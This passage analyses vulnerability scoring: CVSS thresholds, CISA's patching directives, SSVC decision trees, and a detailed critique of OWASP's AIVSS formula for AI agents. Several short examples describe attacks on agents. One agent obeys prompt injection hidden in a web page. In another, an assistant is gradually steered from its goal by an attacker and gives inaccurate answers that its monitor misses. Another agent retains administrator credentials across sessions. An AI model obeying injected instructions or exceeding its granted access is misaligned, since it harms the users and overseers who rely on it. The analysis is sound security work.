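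Martinuz and Ceravolo counted 39,917 CVEs published by the NVD in the 290 days of their 2025 period and 16,255 in the first 90 days of 2026. The daily average rose 31%, from about 138 to 181. The counts don't separate out the flaws that AI helped to find, and the number of CVEs was already growing quickly before 2025.

Their data also give a rough idea of whether exploitation sped up. Of the 2025 CVEs that CISA listed within 210 days of publication, 70 out of 132 (53%) were in the catalog by the end of the first week, compared with 27 out of 44 (61%) for early 2026. A difference that small could easily be chance, and CISA may list a flaw long after the first attack. The number of newly published flaws that ended up in the catalog rose only from 0.46 to 0.49 per day, a much smaller increase than for CVEs overall. Up to March 2026, the extra flaws seem to have created much more sorting work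 than known exploitation, but these figures don't cover flaws published after March.

Older statistics may still become unreliable, because they reflect how much effort attacks used to take. Allodi and Massacci found that attackers exploited medium-complexity flaws mostly when the potential damage was high. Such flaws made up 32.5% of exploited flaws but less than 8% of the NVD. If AI makes attack code easier to write, attackers may start to use flaws that previously took too much effort. EPSS would then underestimate the probability that these flaws will be exploited until its makers retrained it on newer attacks, unless other signs, such as published attack code, raised its estimates.

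The efficiency of fixing every flaw scored 7 or above has changed little so far. *Predictive Vulnerability Scoring System* (Roytman and Jacobs, 2019) put it at about 5% to 7%, and Empirical Security's figure for 2025 is about 6%. If attackers begin to exploit a larger share of all flaws, this percentage will rise even if CVSS gets no better at identifying the exploited ones, because choosing flaws at random would also become more efficient. Comparing the rule with random choice would then be more informative than the percentage alone.

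## Decision trees and patching rules that no longer use the score

The payment card industry requires merchants' systems to stay below a score of 4.0. This cut-off is low, since 2,080 of the 2,592 possible vectors in version 3.1 (80%) reach it.

A fixed threshold can turn a small disagreement between raters into an obligation. Suppose a shop's website has a flaw that lets a logged-in customer read a little of another customer's data, but only after the other customer opens a certain page. The attack works over the network with low complexity, and Scope is Unchanged. If the rater counts opening the page as user interaction, the shop passes:

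Base score = Roundup(1.41 + 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.62) = Roundup(3.48) = 3.5

If the rater doesn't count it, the last constant becomes 0.85 and the shop fails:

Base score = Roundup(1.41 + 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85) = Roundup(4.25) = 4.3

Wunder and colleagues' survey showed that raters often disagree on this question. If the shop were only sorting a list of repairs, the 0.8 points would hardly matter, because either score would put the flaw near the bottom. Rounding can also create the obligation. A local attack that needs no account and no help from a user, and causes only a Low loss of confidentiality, gets 3.93 from the formula, which CVSS rounds up to 4.0.

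### Federal deadlines based on severity

In 2019, CISA set repair deadlines by severity band in *BOD 19-02*, a binding operational directive (BOD) that civilian federal agencies had to follow. Agencies had 15 days to fix a Critical flaw on a system reachable from the internet, and 30 days to fix a High one. The directive set no deadline for Medium flaws, so a rise in score from 6.9 to 7.0 created a deadline, and a rise from 8.9 to 9.0 halved it. An agency that missed a deadline had three working days to return a repair plan, and CISA could raise the matter with the agency's senior managers.

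The deadline could also depend on the version of CVSS. CISA took severity ratings from the NVD and used the latest version available for each flaw. If the NVD had no rating, CISA used the one from its scanning tool. Version 3 raised the scores of some flaws from 7.5 to 9.8, which would have cut an agency's time to fix them from 30 days to 15.

Simple rules get repairs done. CISA says an earlier directive, which gave agencies 30 days to fix critical flaws, substantially reduced the number left open for longer than that. FedTech Magazine's *DHS Order Requires Agencies More Quickly Patch Critical IT Vulnerabilities* (2019) reports that a senior official gave a similar early assessment of BOD 19-02. This is evidence that agencies made the repairs CISA ordered, but not that they suffered fewer break-ins. CISA later warned that the base score "alone is insufficient to drive prioritization", though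 it continued to use severity ratings to set these deadlines.

Some federal patching deadlines were based on known attacks instead of CVSS scores. In 2021, CISA issued BOD 22-01 and set up the KEV catalog. Agencies had to fix the listed flaws within set periods and report their progress, though SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* notes that they faced no penalty for missing the dates. For almost five years, agencies followed both this directive and one based on severity.

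### How SSVC reaches a decision

*Prioritizing Vulnerability Response* (Spring, Householder and colleagues, 2021) proposes replacing the score with a recommended action. Its method, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), works in four steps.

1. **Choose the tree for whoever is deciding.** A supplier decides how soon to write a patch, and a deployer decides how soon to install it. Coordinators, who pass information between the people involved, have trees of their own.

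2. **Answer the questions.** SSVC calls these decision points, and each has a few possible answers. One asks whether attackers are exploiting the flaw, whether only demonstration code exists, or whether there is neither. Others cover how exposed the system is, how much control an attacker gains, and what an attack would do to people's safety and the organisation's mission.

3. **Follow the branches.** Each answer leads to the next question, and the analyst records the evidence for it.

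4. **Read off the action.** In the first version, the possible results were to defer the repair, do it at the next scheduled maintenance, do it sooner than that (out-of-cycle), or do it immediately.

This can reverse the order that CVSS gives. CERT/CC's *Evaluation of the Draft Trees* compares the two methods on nine flaws. One let an attacker record and replay a remote control's signal to make a Medtronic insulin pump deliver a dose. It scored 5.3 in CVSS, but SSVC recommended that both the supplier and the deployer fix it out of cycle. Another gave any ordinary user of a company's treasury software full access to privileged database functions. It scored 8.8, but SSVC recommended waiting for scheduled maintenance. The pump flaw was a much greater threat to people's safety and demonstration code already existed for it, but the CVSS base score takes neither into account.

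Spring and colleagues avoid arithmetic because they think numbers are useful only when people have the data and agree on how to measure, and they think vulnerability management has neither. A tree also doesn't need to assume how far Low is from High, since nobody adds the answers together. The designers choose the action at the end of each path and can change one without affecting the others, whereas changing the 0.22 for a Low loss in CVSS would change hundreds of scores.

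However, a method isn't sound just because it can be drawn as a tree. Spring and colleagues point out that the CVSS formula can itself be written as a tree with 2,592 endpoints. They also compared eight kinds of method against six design goals, and only decision trees met all six. But two of the goals required the output to be a decision and to be qualitative, so no numerical score could have met them all. Spring and colleagues call the trees themselves hypotheses that need testing before anyone can consider them fit for use.

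### A pilot with six analysts

CERT/CC tested whether analysts would reach the same results for the nine flaws. Six analysts rated each flaw twice, once as its supplier and once as an organisation using the product. All six worked from the same information sheets, so no disagreement could come from one analyst finding a report that another had missed.

The table gives Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. The last column shows the largest difference between any two analysts on a single flaw.

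| Question or result | Kappa | Largest disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| State of exploitation | 0.807 | 1 step out of 2 |
| Technical impact | 0.679 | 1 out of 1 |
| Exposure | 0.480 | 1 out of 2 |
| Value of the supplier's products | 0.257 | 1 out of 1 |
| Mission impact | 0.146 | 2 out of 4 |
| Safety impact | 0.122 | 2 out of 4 |
| Recommendation to deployers | 0.295 | 2 out of 3 |
| Recommendation to suppliers | 0.226 | 1 out of 3 |

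The analysts mostly agreed about whether attacks were happening and how much control they gave attackers. They agreed much less about the consequences, so their recommendations also differed. For at least one flaw, two analysts acting as deployers made recommendations two steps apart, which could mean one would defer the repair and the other would do it out-of-cycle.

Kappa understates some of the agreement because it counts a disagreement between neighbouring answers the same as one between opposite answers. Other features of the pilot probably raised the measured agreement. Five of the six analysts had written the method, and CERT/CC calculated the figures after the group had discussed its differences, so the figures may include answers that analysts changed during the discussion. CERT/CC then made about ten improvements, such as dropping the question about the value of the supplier's products,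 but did not repeat the test. The pilot is therefore not evidence that analysts agree more about SSVC's recommendations than about CVSS scores.

### The deadlines of BOD 26-04

CISA published its own SSVC guide in 2022, and on 10 June 2026 it based mandatory deadlines on the method. The new directive, BOD 26-04, replaces both BOD 19-02 and BOD 22-01, as ExecutiveGov reports. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) asks four questions:

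- **Exposure:** Is the vulnerable machine publicly exposed?
- **KEV listing:** Is the flaw in the KEV catalog?
- **Automation:** Can an attacker automate all the steps needed to exploit it?
- **Technical impact:** Does the attacker gain partial or total control of the machine?

The CVSS score isn't among them. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* defines the answers and lists all 16 combinations, which fit into a small table:

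| In KEV? | Exposed? | Not automatable, partial control | Not automatable, total control | Automatable, partial control | Automatable, total control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Next upgrade | Next upgrade | 60 days | 60 days |
| No | Yes | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| Yes | No | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days + check |
| Yes | Yes | 14 days | 3 days + check | 3 days | 3 days + check |

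"Check" means the agency must also investigate whether an intruder has already got in. "Next upgrade" means the machine's next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild, so it has no fixed date.

Agencies must meet these deadlines from 7 December 2026, according to FedRAMP (2026), the programme that certifies cloud services for federal use. CISA began applying the directive to newly listed flaws before then. MeriTalk's *CISA Sets Oct. 29 Deadline for Federal Agencies* reports that on 26 October CISA added two flaws in PHP, a language that runs many websites, to the catalog and gave agencies three days to fix them and check for intruders.

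The four questions avoid the worst disagreements in the pilot. Anyone can look up whether a flaw is in a catalog, and technical impact had the second-highest agreement. CISA left out mission and safety, which had the lowest agreement. As a result, the table gives a flaw in an insulin pump and a flaw in a canteen's menu page the same deadline if the four answers match.

Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026) summarises the rule as three days for any flaw that meets at least three of the four criteria. CISA's table is close to the simple count this suggests, but no system that adds fixed points for each answer could reproduce it. On an unexposed machine, a KEV listing alone leads to a 14-day deadline, while automation and total control together lead to 60 days. On an exposed machine, the listing still leads to 14 days, but automation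 and total control together now lead to three. With fixed points, the listing would have to rank above the other two combined in both cases or in neither. A table has the advantage over a sum that it can treat the two cases differently.

### The same 9.8 under different conditions

Suppose a flaw lets anyone who can reach a server over a network take full control of it, without an account or a user's help. It has a CVSS score of 9.8, and attackers can automate the attack.

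If an agency runs the affected program on a server that outsiders can't reach, and CISA hasn't listed the flaw in its KEV catalog, the answers are no, no, yes and total, and the agency has 60 days to patch. If the program runs on a public website and CISA has listed the flaw, the answers are yes, yes, yes and total. The agency then has three days and must also check for intruders. The base score is 9.8 in both cases, because neither the server's location nor the KEV listing affects it.

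Moving the program to the public website shortens the deadline from 60 days to three, even if CISA hasn't listed the flaw. If CISA lists the flaw while the server is still internal, the deadline also drops to three days, and the listing adds the check.

A low-scoring flaw can also have a short deadline. A remote flaw that leaks a little information might score 5.3, and BOD 19-02 set no deadline for that score. BOD 26-04 allows three days to fix the same flaw if it is in the catalog, the attack is automatable and the machine is exposed.

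The table therefore still has thresholds, and a single answer can make more difference than the step from High to Critical did under BOD 19-02. But an agency can change some of the answers. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* explains that CISA treats the deadlines as dynamic and that taking a system off the internet can extend the deadline. Under BOD 19-02, an agency could avoid the deadline by taking the system off the internet, but while the system stayed online, other defences didn't change the vulnerability's severity rating.

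### Coarse answers, missing data and judgements

Yes-or-no questions lose information. Both PHP flaws scored 9.2 and could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. Three days before CISA listed them, the security company CrowdStrike said that it had seen probing and failed attempts but no successful attack, and that a reliable attack had to be adapted to each target's version of PHP and other software. An analyst could reasonably conclude from this that attackers can't reliably automate the attack. If the flaws give an attacker total control of an exposed server, that analyst's deadline before the listing would have been 14 days. For an analyst who expected attackers to automate the attack for common set-ups, it would have been three days. After the listing, the deadline was three days either way, because the table doesn't separate failed attacks from successful ones.

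The answers may also be missing. CISA says it publishes them for every CVE, apart from exposure, which each agency has to assess for itself. Garrity, in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA’s Accelerated Remediation Timelines*, reports that only 45.8% of CVEs have CISA's SSVC values, so agencies would have to assess automation and technical impact themselves for the rest. His employer, VulnCheck, sells data to fill the gap. Many of the missing CVEs may be old ones that few agencies still need to fix, but his figure still contradicts CISA's claim to cover every CVE.

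FedRAMP tells cloud providers to assume that an attack is automatable unless they have evidence that it isn't. This is cautious, but for an unlisted flaw that gives total control of an exposed machine, it cuts the time allowed from 14 days to three.

A "no" to the KEV question means only that CISA hasn't listed the flaw, and the catalog has left out most of the flaws that EPSS's sensors saw attackers targeting. Even without a listing, an agency must patch an exposed machine within three days if the flaw is automatable and gives total control, but it doesn't have to check whether an attacker has already broken in.

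Some of the table's choices are judgements about what matters. *CISA orders federal agencies to “patch smarter”* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that CISA puts public machines first because it believes attackers already inside a network rely mainly on stolen passwords and poor configurations. This may be right on average, but the table lets agencies leave an internal flaw that gives total control until the next upgrade if it is unlisted and not automatable. An agency that keeps its most sensitive records on internal servers might want a different order.

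The three-day deadline also reflects what CISA thinks agencies can manage. Chris Butera, CISA's acting head of cybersecurity, told reporters that the agency hadn't chosen 24 hours for this reason. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV catalog, welcomed the clearer rules but doubted that more than a hundred agencies could meet even the three-day deadline. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* quotes Verizon figures that support his doubts, though they aren't limited to federal agencies. In 2025, organisations fully fixed only 26% of their KEV flaws, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to a full fix was 43 days.

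The rules are meant to leave agencies with fewer urgent repairs. When CISA applied them to one large agency's vulnerabilities, about 1% needed a repair within three days, and more than 60% could wait until the next upgrade. That would free a lot of time, but the result comes from a single agency and doesn't show how many of the postponed flaws attackers would later exploit. Measuring that would require the coverage and efficiency tests researchers have applied to CVSS and EPSS.

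### Where numbers still help

A table with five possible results can't put a long list in order. If 60,000 of an agency's 100,000 open vulnerabilities can wait until the next upgrade, the table doesn't show which of them to fix first. The agency could sort them by EPSS probability, or by CVSS score if it wants to start with those that could do the most damage. Thorsten Rosendahl of Cisco Talos recommends considering EPSS when deciding how quickly to patch. CVSS is less useful for sorting the highest-scoring flaws, because thousands of them tie at 9.8.

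Numbers also make it easier to compare organisations. Two companies that use the same vector get the same base score, whatever business they are in. SSVC is designed to allow different results for different organisations. A flaw in Apache Struts, a tool for building web applications, had a CVSS score of 10.0 for everyone, but the SSVC pilot recommended an immediate repair by the supplier and only an out-of-cycle one by the deployer. A reader who sees "out-of-cycle" on another company's list therefore needs to know whose tree produced it.

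Organisations that share a tree can still compare how many deadlines they miss, as federal agencies will be able to under BOD 26-04. But a software supplier with customers in hospitals, banks and shops can't publish one deadline that suits them all. It can publish a vector and a score, and let each customer decide how urgent the repair is. Organisations can also combine the two approaches, using a table to set deadlines and a number to order the repairs that share one. OWASP's AIVSS likewise adds a decision tree to its score for AI agents.

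## The OWASP formula for AI vulnerabilities

The AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), developed by an OWASP group that Ken Huang leads, starts from a CVSS score and raises it according to what an AI agent can do. An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans its own steps and carries them out through tools such as email, databases and command lines. In *Decoding the Future of AI Security*, Huang argues that traditional scoring systems struggle with agents because those systems were designed for conventional software.

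OWASP gives the example of SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker insert commands into a database query. It gives the flaw a CVSS score of 8.0 in a passive reporting tool, but calls it catastrophic in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor.

The example is weaker than it looks because an attacker who can read a database through SQL injection already has the data, and CVSS already rates that as a High loss of confidentiality. If the agent goes on to damage other systems, CVSS 4.0 has separate metrics for those losses. CVSS therefore captures some of the effects of autonomy and tool use, though it doesn't measure either directly.

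The case is stronger for unpredictable behaviour. Suppose an attacker uses prompt injection, hiding instructions in a web page, and an agent that reads the page obeys them three times in ten. CVSS cannot record that success rate. It also does not represent harms well, such as a chatbot giving a patient the wrong dose, when they are not losses of confidentiality, integrity or availability.

### A 2024 test of the old scores

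Mansour Bahar and Wazan, who argued that jailbreaks fit poorly among technical vulnerabilities, also tested CVSS and other existing scoring systems on 56 published attacks against language models. Three language models rated the attacks, and the researchers averaged their answers. The scores varied very little from attack to attack, as measured by the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). The researchers concluded that many of the scoring systems' questions, especially those with a fixed set of answers, are unsuitable for such attacks.

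The test can't establish that conclusion, though it is plausible. Averaging three raters pulls scores towards the middle. The attacks also had a lot in common, since nearly anyone can send text to a public chatbot. A good scoring system should give similar attacks similar scores, so showing that these scores were too close together would require an independent measure of how much the attacks differed in severity. The result dates from 2024, and later work on bug bounty reports found that language models tend to rate flaws too high, which could also narrow the range of scores.

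### A first draft that rated everything Low

Huang put an early version of AIVSS on GitHub around the end of 2024. *Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System AIVSS* gives this formula:

AIVSS = (w₁ × Base + w₂ × AI + w₃ × Impact) × Temporal × Mitigation

The terms are as follows.

- Base is the product of five CVSS constants, for Attack Vector, Attack Complexity, Privileges Required, User Interaction and Scope. The first four have the version 3.1 values, and Scope is 1.0 or 1.5. The draft mentions a further scope multiplier but doesn't define it, and its worked example leaves it out.
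- AI is the product of nine ratings, each from 0 (no known weakness) to 1 (severe), and a multiplier of 1.0 to 1.5 for the model's complexity. The nine cover model robustness, data sensitivity, ethical implications, decision criticality, adaptability, exposure to adversarial attacks, lifecycle weaknesses, governance, and a list of threats to language models from the Cloud Security Alliance.
- Impact is the average of four ratings from 0 to 1, for confidentiality, integrity, availability and harm to society.
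- Temporal is at most 1 and falls if, for example, a fix exists.
- Mitigation runs from 1.0 for strong defences to 1.5 for weak ones or none.

The draft suggests weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and explains the 0.5 only as a way to give more weight to AI-specific risks. One calculator in the same repository uses 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 instead, and another uses 0.25, 0.45 and 0.30. Both calculators multiply only five of the nine AI ratings.

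The scale is supposed to run from 0 to 10, with Critical starting at 9.0. But suppose every answer is the worst possible:

Base = 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 × 1.5 = 0.71

AIVSS = (0.3 × 0.71 + 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 1) × 1 × 1.5 = 1.7

With the suggested weights, the most severe possible vulnerability is therefore rated Low. The draft takes its constants from CVSS but omits the multipliers, such as 8.22, that spread them over the scale. Neither calculator can return a score as high as 1.0.

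Multiplying nine ratings can also give a low product when most or all of them are high. If all nine are 0.7, a rating the draft classes as critical or high, their product is 0.04. If eight are 1 and the ninth is 0, the product is 0, so one excellent safeguard cancels eight severe weaknesses.

Some inputs also move the score the wrong way. In the draft's worked example, a flaw has High attack complexity, but according to a comment in the code, complexity is lower in this setting. That should raise the score, because the attack is easier. Instead, the code halves the complexity constant from 0.44 to 0.22, which lowers the final score from 0.27 to 0.23. Choosing Low complexity, with its constant of 0.77, would have raised the score to 0.33. (These scores are recalculated, because the draft's own total of 0.323 doesn't follow from its inputs.) In the second calculator, rating the model's robustness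 as "Very High" gives the highest value, 1.00, so a more robust model is scored as more dangerous.

The draft was published with a request for corrections, so it would be unfair to judge today's AIVSS by it. But it shows how easily a formula can look finished when nobody has tested it on extreme cases.

### From version 0.5 to version 0.8

OWASP released version 0.5 on 30 July 2025, according to TrustThink's *AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)* (2025). OWASP limited this version to agents, replaced the nine ratings with ten "amplification factors", and combined them with a CVSS 4.0 score and a threat multiplier. It asked for comments and planned to publish version 1.0 soon. *OWASP Introduces AI Vulnerability Scoring System for Emerging Threats* (2025) still described the system as a draft that November, with version 1.0 expected in 2026. Version 0.8, from March 2026, appears to be the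 latest.

Version 0.8 has a new formula. OWASP first calculates an "uplift", called the Agentic AI Risk Score (AARS), and adds it to the CVSS score:

AARS = (10 − CVSS) × (Factor sum ÷ 10) × Threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + AARS) × Mitigation factor

CVSS is the version 4.0 base score. The factor sum adds the ten factors, each rated 0, 0.5 or 1. The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 (the default) if a working demonstration exists, and 0.50 if neither is known. The mitigation factor is 1.00 (the default) for weak or no defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. The result is rounded to the nearest tenth.

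The agent's abilities thus fill part of the gap between the CVSS score and 10. Scores can now reach 10, which fixes the early draft's scaling problem, and a higher factor rating can never lower the score.

### Scoring a manipulated assistant

In one of OWASP's ten worked examples, an attacker gradually steers the goal of a long-running online assistant through conversation. The assistant starts to give inaccurate answers, and the monitoring software notices nothing. OWASP rates the losses of confidentiality and integrity as Low and the attack complexity as High, for a CVSS score of 2.1. It then rates the ten factors:

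| Factor | What earns a full 1.0 | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acts in live or critical systems without human approval | 0.5 |
| Tools | Broad, powerful tools, such as control of cloud accounts | 0 |
| Language | Plain-language prompts directly drive planning and actions | 1 |
| Context | Broad signals from its surroundings drive its decisions | 1 |
| Non-determinism | Behaviour varies widely and guardrails are weak | 1 |
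| Opacity | Nobody can trace why it took an action | 1 |
| Persistence | Long-term memory lasts from one session to the next | 1 |
| Identity | Can take on other roles or cross between customers' accounts | 0 |
| Multi-agent | Complex coordination with other agents | 0 |
| Self-modification | Can alter its tools or control flow, or write and run code | 1 |

The ratings add up to 6.5. With the default multipliers:

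AARS = (10 − 2.1) × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98

AIVSS = (2.1 + 4.98) × 1.00 = 7.08, which rounds to 7.1

The assistant's flaw goes from Low to High, and 70% of its score comes from the ten factors.

OWASP gives self-modification a 1 because the assistant updates its own goal during the conversation. But under OWASP's definitions, an agent that can change only its instructions or settings gets 0.5, and a 1 requires it to alter tools or control flow or to run code. The assistant does none of those things in this example. Changing only this rating to 0.5 makes the sum 6.0 and the score 6.7, which is Medium.

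Changing one weight can have the same effect. The formula weights all ten factors equally, and OWASP doesn't explain why. If Tools counted double, on the grounds that an agent with powerful tools can do more damage, the assistant's share would be 6.5 ÷ 11 and its score 6.6. If Language counted double instead, the score would be 7.3. OWASP publishes a table of the factors that matter most for each type of risk, but the formula doesn't use it. For this type, the table lists Language, Autonomy, Non-determinism and Context, and doubling those four would give a score of 7.6.

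Equal weights also mean that very different agents can get the same score. A chatbot that can only talk might score 1 for language, context, non-determinism, opacity and persistence, and 0 for the other five factors. Another agent might score 1 for autonomy, tools, identity, multi-agent coordination and self-modification, and 0 for the rest. Both have a factor sum of 5.0, so a flaw with the same CVSS score gets the same AIVSS score in both, though a security team would surely worry more about the second.

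### Where the other numbers come from

OWASP is more open about one of its numbers than FIRST was about the CVSS constants. It says that the project agreed on the provisional mitigation factor of 0.67 by consensus and will adjust it once organisations report how well their defences work. That is a reasonable way to start, provided that organisations do report this data.

OWASP argues that the threat multiplier should be almost as high for a demonstrated attack as for a real one, because attackers can often copy a prompt injection word for word and AI tools can increasingly turn a description of a flaw into a working attack. This supports a value close to 1 for demonstrations, but OWASP gives no measurements to support it and doesn't explain why it chose 0.97 or why the multiplier for an unreported flaw should be exactly half.

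OWASP also acknowledges the objection to arithmetic on ordinal scales. It warns users not to average AIVSS scores and tells them to treat scores in the same severity band as equivalent. But the warning covers only the use of finished scores. The formula that produces them subtracts a CVSS score from 10, adds up ten ratings on ordinal scales and multiplies the results. The advice about bands also has the odd result that a 7.1 and an 8.9 count as equal while a 6.9 and a 7.1 count as different, so the half-point dispute about self-modification matters more than a 1.8-point difference within the High band.

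### Ten examples, two severity bands

The next table lists all ten of OWASP's worked examples. The last column gives each risk type's approximate rank in a December 2025 survey of the project's contributors.

| Risk | CVSS 4.0 | Factor sum | AIVSS | Place in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent exploitation | 9.4 | 9.5 | 10.0 | Upper middle |
| Tool misuse | 9.4 | 9.0 | 9.9 | Upper middle |
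| Supply chain | 9.3 | 6.5 | 9.7 | Middle |
| Access control violation | 8.7 | 8.0 | 9.7 | First |
| Cascading failures | 7.1 | 8.0 | 9.4 | Low |
| Identity impersonation | 7.4 | 7.5 | 9.3 | Middle |
| Critical systems | 6.9 | 7.5 | 9.2 | Near the top |
| Memory manipulation | 5.8 | 7.5 | 8.9 | Upper middle |
| Untraceability | 5.3 | 6.5 | 8.3 | Low |
| Goal manipulation | 2.1 | 6.5 | 7.1 | Near the top |

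CVSS spreads the ten examples over all four bands, from Low to Critical, while AIVSS rates seven Critical and three High. The coefficient of variation, which Mansour Bahar and Wazan used to argue that existing scores vary too little, falls from 31% under CVSS to 9% under AIVSS. High scores are expected, because OWASP chose ten serious risks and assumed no effective mitigation. Still, a team that followed the advice to treat scores within a band as equal would give seven of the ten top priority.

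The formula makes this bunching unavoidable. Leaving out mitigation, it can be rewritten as:

AIVSS = 10 − (10 − CVSS) × (1 − Factor sum ÷ 10 × Threat multiplier)

When the factor sum is 7.5, close to the average of the ten examples, the last bracket is 0.27. Two flaws a full point apart in CVSS then end up only 0.27 points apart, and any flaw that scores about 6.2 or more in CVSS becomes Critical.

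Harmless flaws get high scores too. CVSS gives a flaw that causes no loss a score of 0, and version 0.8 has no rule that keeps it there:

AIVSS = 0 + 10 × 0.75 × 0.97 = 7.3

So a flaw that does no damage at all would be High in such an agent. OWASP advises that when the factors contribute most of a score, patching the flaw won't help much unless the owner also restricts the agent. That is true of the score: even if a patch reduced the manipulated assistant's CVSS score from 2.1 to 0, its AIVSS score would fall only from 7.1 to 6.3, although the flaw could no longer hurt anyone. Restricting the agent may still be good advice, because the next flaw will do less damage if the agent has fewer tools, but then the score mostly reflects the agent rather than the flaw.

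OWASP says that AIVSS can significantly reorder flaws compared with CVSS. In its own examples, only two neighbouring flaws, cascading failures and identity impersonation, change places, and both end up Critical. If the factors describe the agent, all flaws in the same agent have the same factor sum, and those with the same threat and mitigation ratings keep their CVSS order. A company that runs one agent would then learn nothing new about which of these flaws to fix first. Flaws that tie in CVSS 4.0, such as a remote leak and a remote crash that both score 8.7, would also tie in AIVSS.

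### What is the rater rating?

It isn't clear that the factors describe the agent. OWASP defines them as properties of the agent, such as whether it keeps a memory between sessions, but in its examples it often rates how much a factor matters to the attack. For example, it gives a compromised software library 0 for language because plain language plays no part in the attack, even if people normally talk to the agent.

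Other ratings concern something else. In the untraceability example, the agent fails to record its actions. OWASP gives it 0.5 for persistence because the gaps in the logs remain until someone fixes the defect, a reason unrelated to memory. In the impersonation example, a criminal uses a deepfake to extort money from a chief executive, and OWASP rates the autonomy and tools of the criminal's system.

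Two careful raters could therefore give quite different answers if one rates what the agent can do and the other rates only what the attack uses. For the compromised library, changing language and context from 0 to 1 would raise the score only from 9.7 to 9.9, because its CVSS score of 9.3 is already close to the maximum of 10. In the untraceability example, the same two changes would raise the score from 8.3 to 9.2, which moves it from High to Critical.

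Mistakes in the CVSS half also carry over into the AIVSS score. For the manipulated assistant, OWASP rated User Interaction as Active because the attacker has to hold a conversation. But the CVSS rating depends on whether someone other than the attacker must take part. If nobody else has to, the correct rating is None, which would raise the CVSS score in FIRST's table from 2.1 to 6.3 and make the AIVSS score 8.6. Wunder and colleagues found that experienced raters often disagree about User Interaction, and AIVSS requires raters to score that metric and the other ten in CVSS 4.0, plus ten of its own.

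OWASP does not report having different people score the same agent. Even a small test, like CERT/CC's pilot of SSVC with six analysts, would probably have exposed the confusion over what the factors describe.

### Counting the same thing twice

OWASP tells raters to judge the damage to other systems by everything a compromised agent can reach through its tools, delegated tasks and contact with other agents. These capabilities raise the CVSS score, then raise the AIVSS score again through its ratings for tools, identity and multi-agent coordination.

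In the tool misuse example, the agent's connection to internal development tools is OWASP's reason for rating the losses on other systems as High. The same connection earns it a 1 for tools and another 1 for multi-agent coordination. The effect is small here, because CVSS is already at 9.4:

Extra points = (10 − 9.4) × 0.2 × 0.97 = 0.12

Double counting has a larger effect on flaws with lower CVSS scores. In the untraceability example, the flaw consists entirely of missing logs. CVSS counts them as a Low loss of integrity, and AIVSS counts them again as full opacity, which adds 0.46 points. All ten examples get the full 1 for opacity, so it doesn't help distinguish between them.

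The formula can also count the same defence twice. Requiring human approval for every action lowers the autonomy rating and may also qualify the system for a better mitigation factor. Strict limits on tools work the same way. This double counting could encourage owners to add defences, but it makes a one-point drop in the score hard to interpret.

Unpredictable behaviour can lower one half of the score while raising the other. OWASP rated the attack on the assistant as highly complex partly because it takes trial and error, which lowers the CVSS score. It then gave the assistant a 1 for non-determinism because its responses vary so much, which raises the AIVSS score. Unpredictability can make an agent harder to defend, but it can also make an attack fail. A measured attack success rate would be better evidence than either rating, but neither CVSS nor AIVSS requires one.

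### Severity, risk and missing harms

OWASP calls AIVSS both a measure of severity and a measure of risk. The threat multiplier is its only reference to actual attacks, and it applies only to the uplift. Take the access control example, in which an agent keeps an administrator's credentials from an earlier session. It scores 9.7 with the default multiplier. If nobody had ever demonstrated the attack, it would score:

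AIVSS = 8.7 + 1.3 × 0.80 × 0.50 = 9.2

That is still Critical. In CVSS 4.0, the same information can lower a remote leak's score by about two points. AIVSS loses most of that adjustment because it starts from the base score.

The mitigation factor affects the result much more, because it multiplies the whole score. Strong defences take the tool misuse example from 9.9 to 6.6, well below its CVSS score of 9.4, even though OWASP describes the CVSS score as a floor on the risk. With strong defences no flaw can score above 6.7, so none can be High, and with partial defences none can be Critical. A rater's opinion of the defences can therefore outweigh everything else in the assessment. To limit wishful thinking, OWASP requires evidence before anyone claims effective mitigation.

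The formula also leaves out the kind of harm that was the best reason for a new score. The early draft had ratings for ethical implications, critical decisions and harm to society, but none of the ten factors in version 0.8 covers who is harmed. In the critical systems example, an agent that has received false data shuts down a city's water supply. OWASP rates the losses of integrity and availability as High and records no losses on any other system, which gives a CVSS score of 6.9. The ten factors raise this to 9.2, mainly because the agent is autonomous, opaque and well connected. An equally autonomous and opaque agent that shut down a car park's ticket machines would get the same 9.2.

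The formula also works poorly for jailbreaks. If a jailbreak has a CVSS score of 0 because it causes no technical loss, its AIVSS score depends entirely on the agent, the threat multiplier and the defences. A jailbreak that produces insults could then get the same score as one that produces instructions for a weapon.

### The project's answers and its survey

OWASP says version 0.8 incorporates more than 1,000 public comments on version 0.5, and its review board includes people from NIST, Anthropic, Stanford and Harvard. This process is far more open than the one behind CVSS version 1. Comments can improve definitions, but they can't show whether raters agree or whether high scores go to the flaws that do the most harm.

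The project is also working on a decision tree based on SSVC, to turn scores into actions that suit each organisation. Version 0.8 links to the tree, which is a separate draft. OWASP intends people to use the tree and the score together. If the tree takes the AIVSS band as an input, it will inherit the bunching of scores at the top. Using tools, autonomy and exposure as direct inputs instead would avoid that.

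AIVSS has the advantage of continuity with existing tools. Security teams already know the 0 to 10 scale, the four bands and the CVSS vector, and OWASP supplies a standard file format that records every answer behind a score. But the familiar scale may mislead people. The bands have the same names and limits as in CVSS, yet OWASP warns that AIVSS scores aren't directly comparable with CVSS base scores. AIVSS also needs a CVSS version 4.0 score to start from, which most CVEs published in 2025 lacked.

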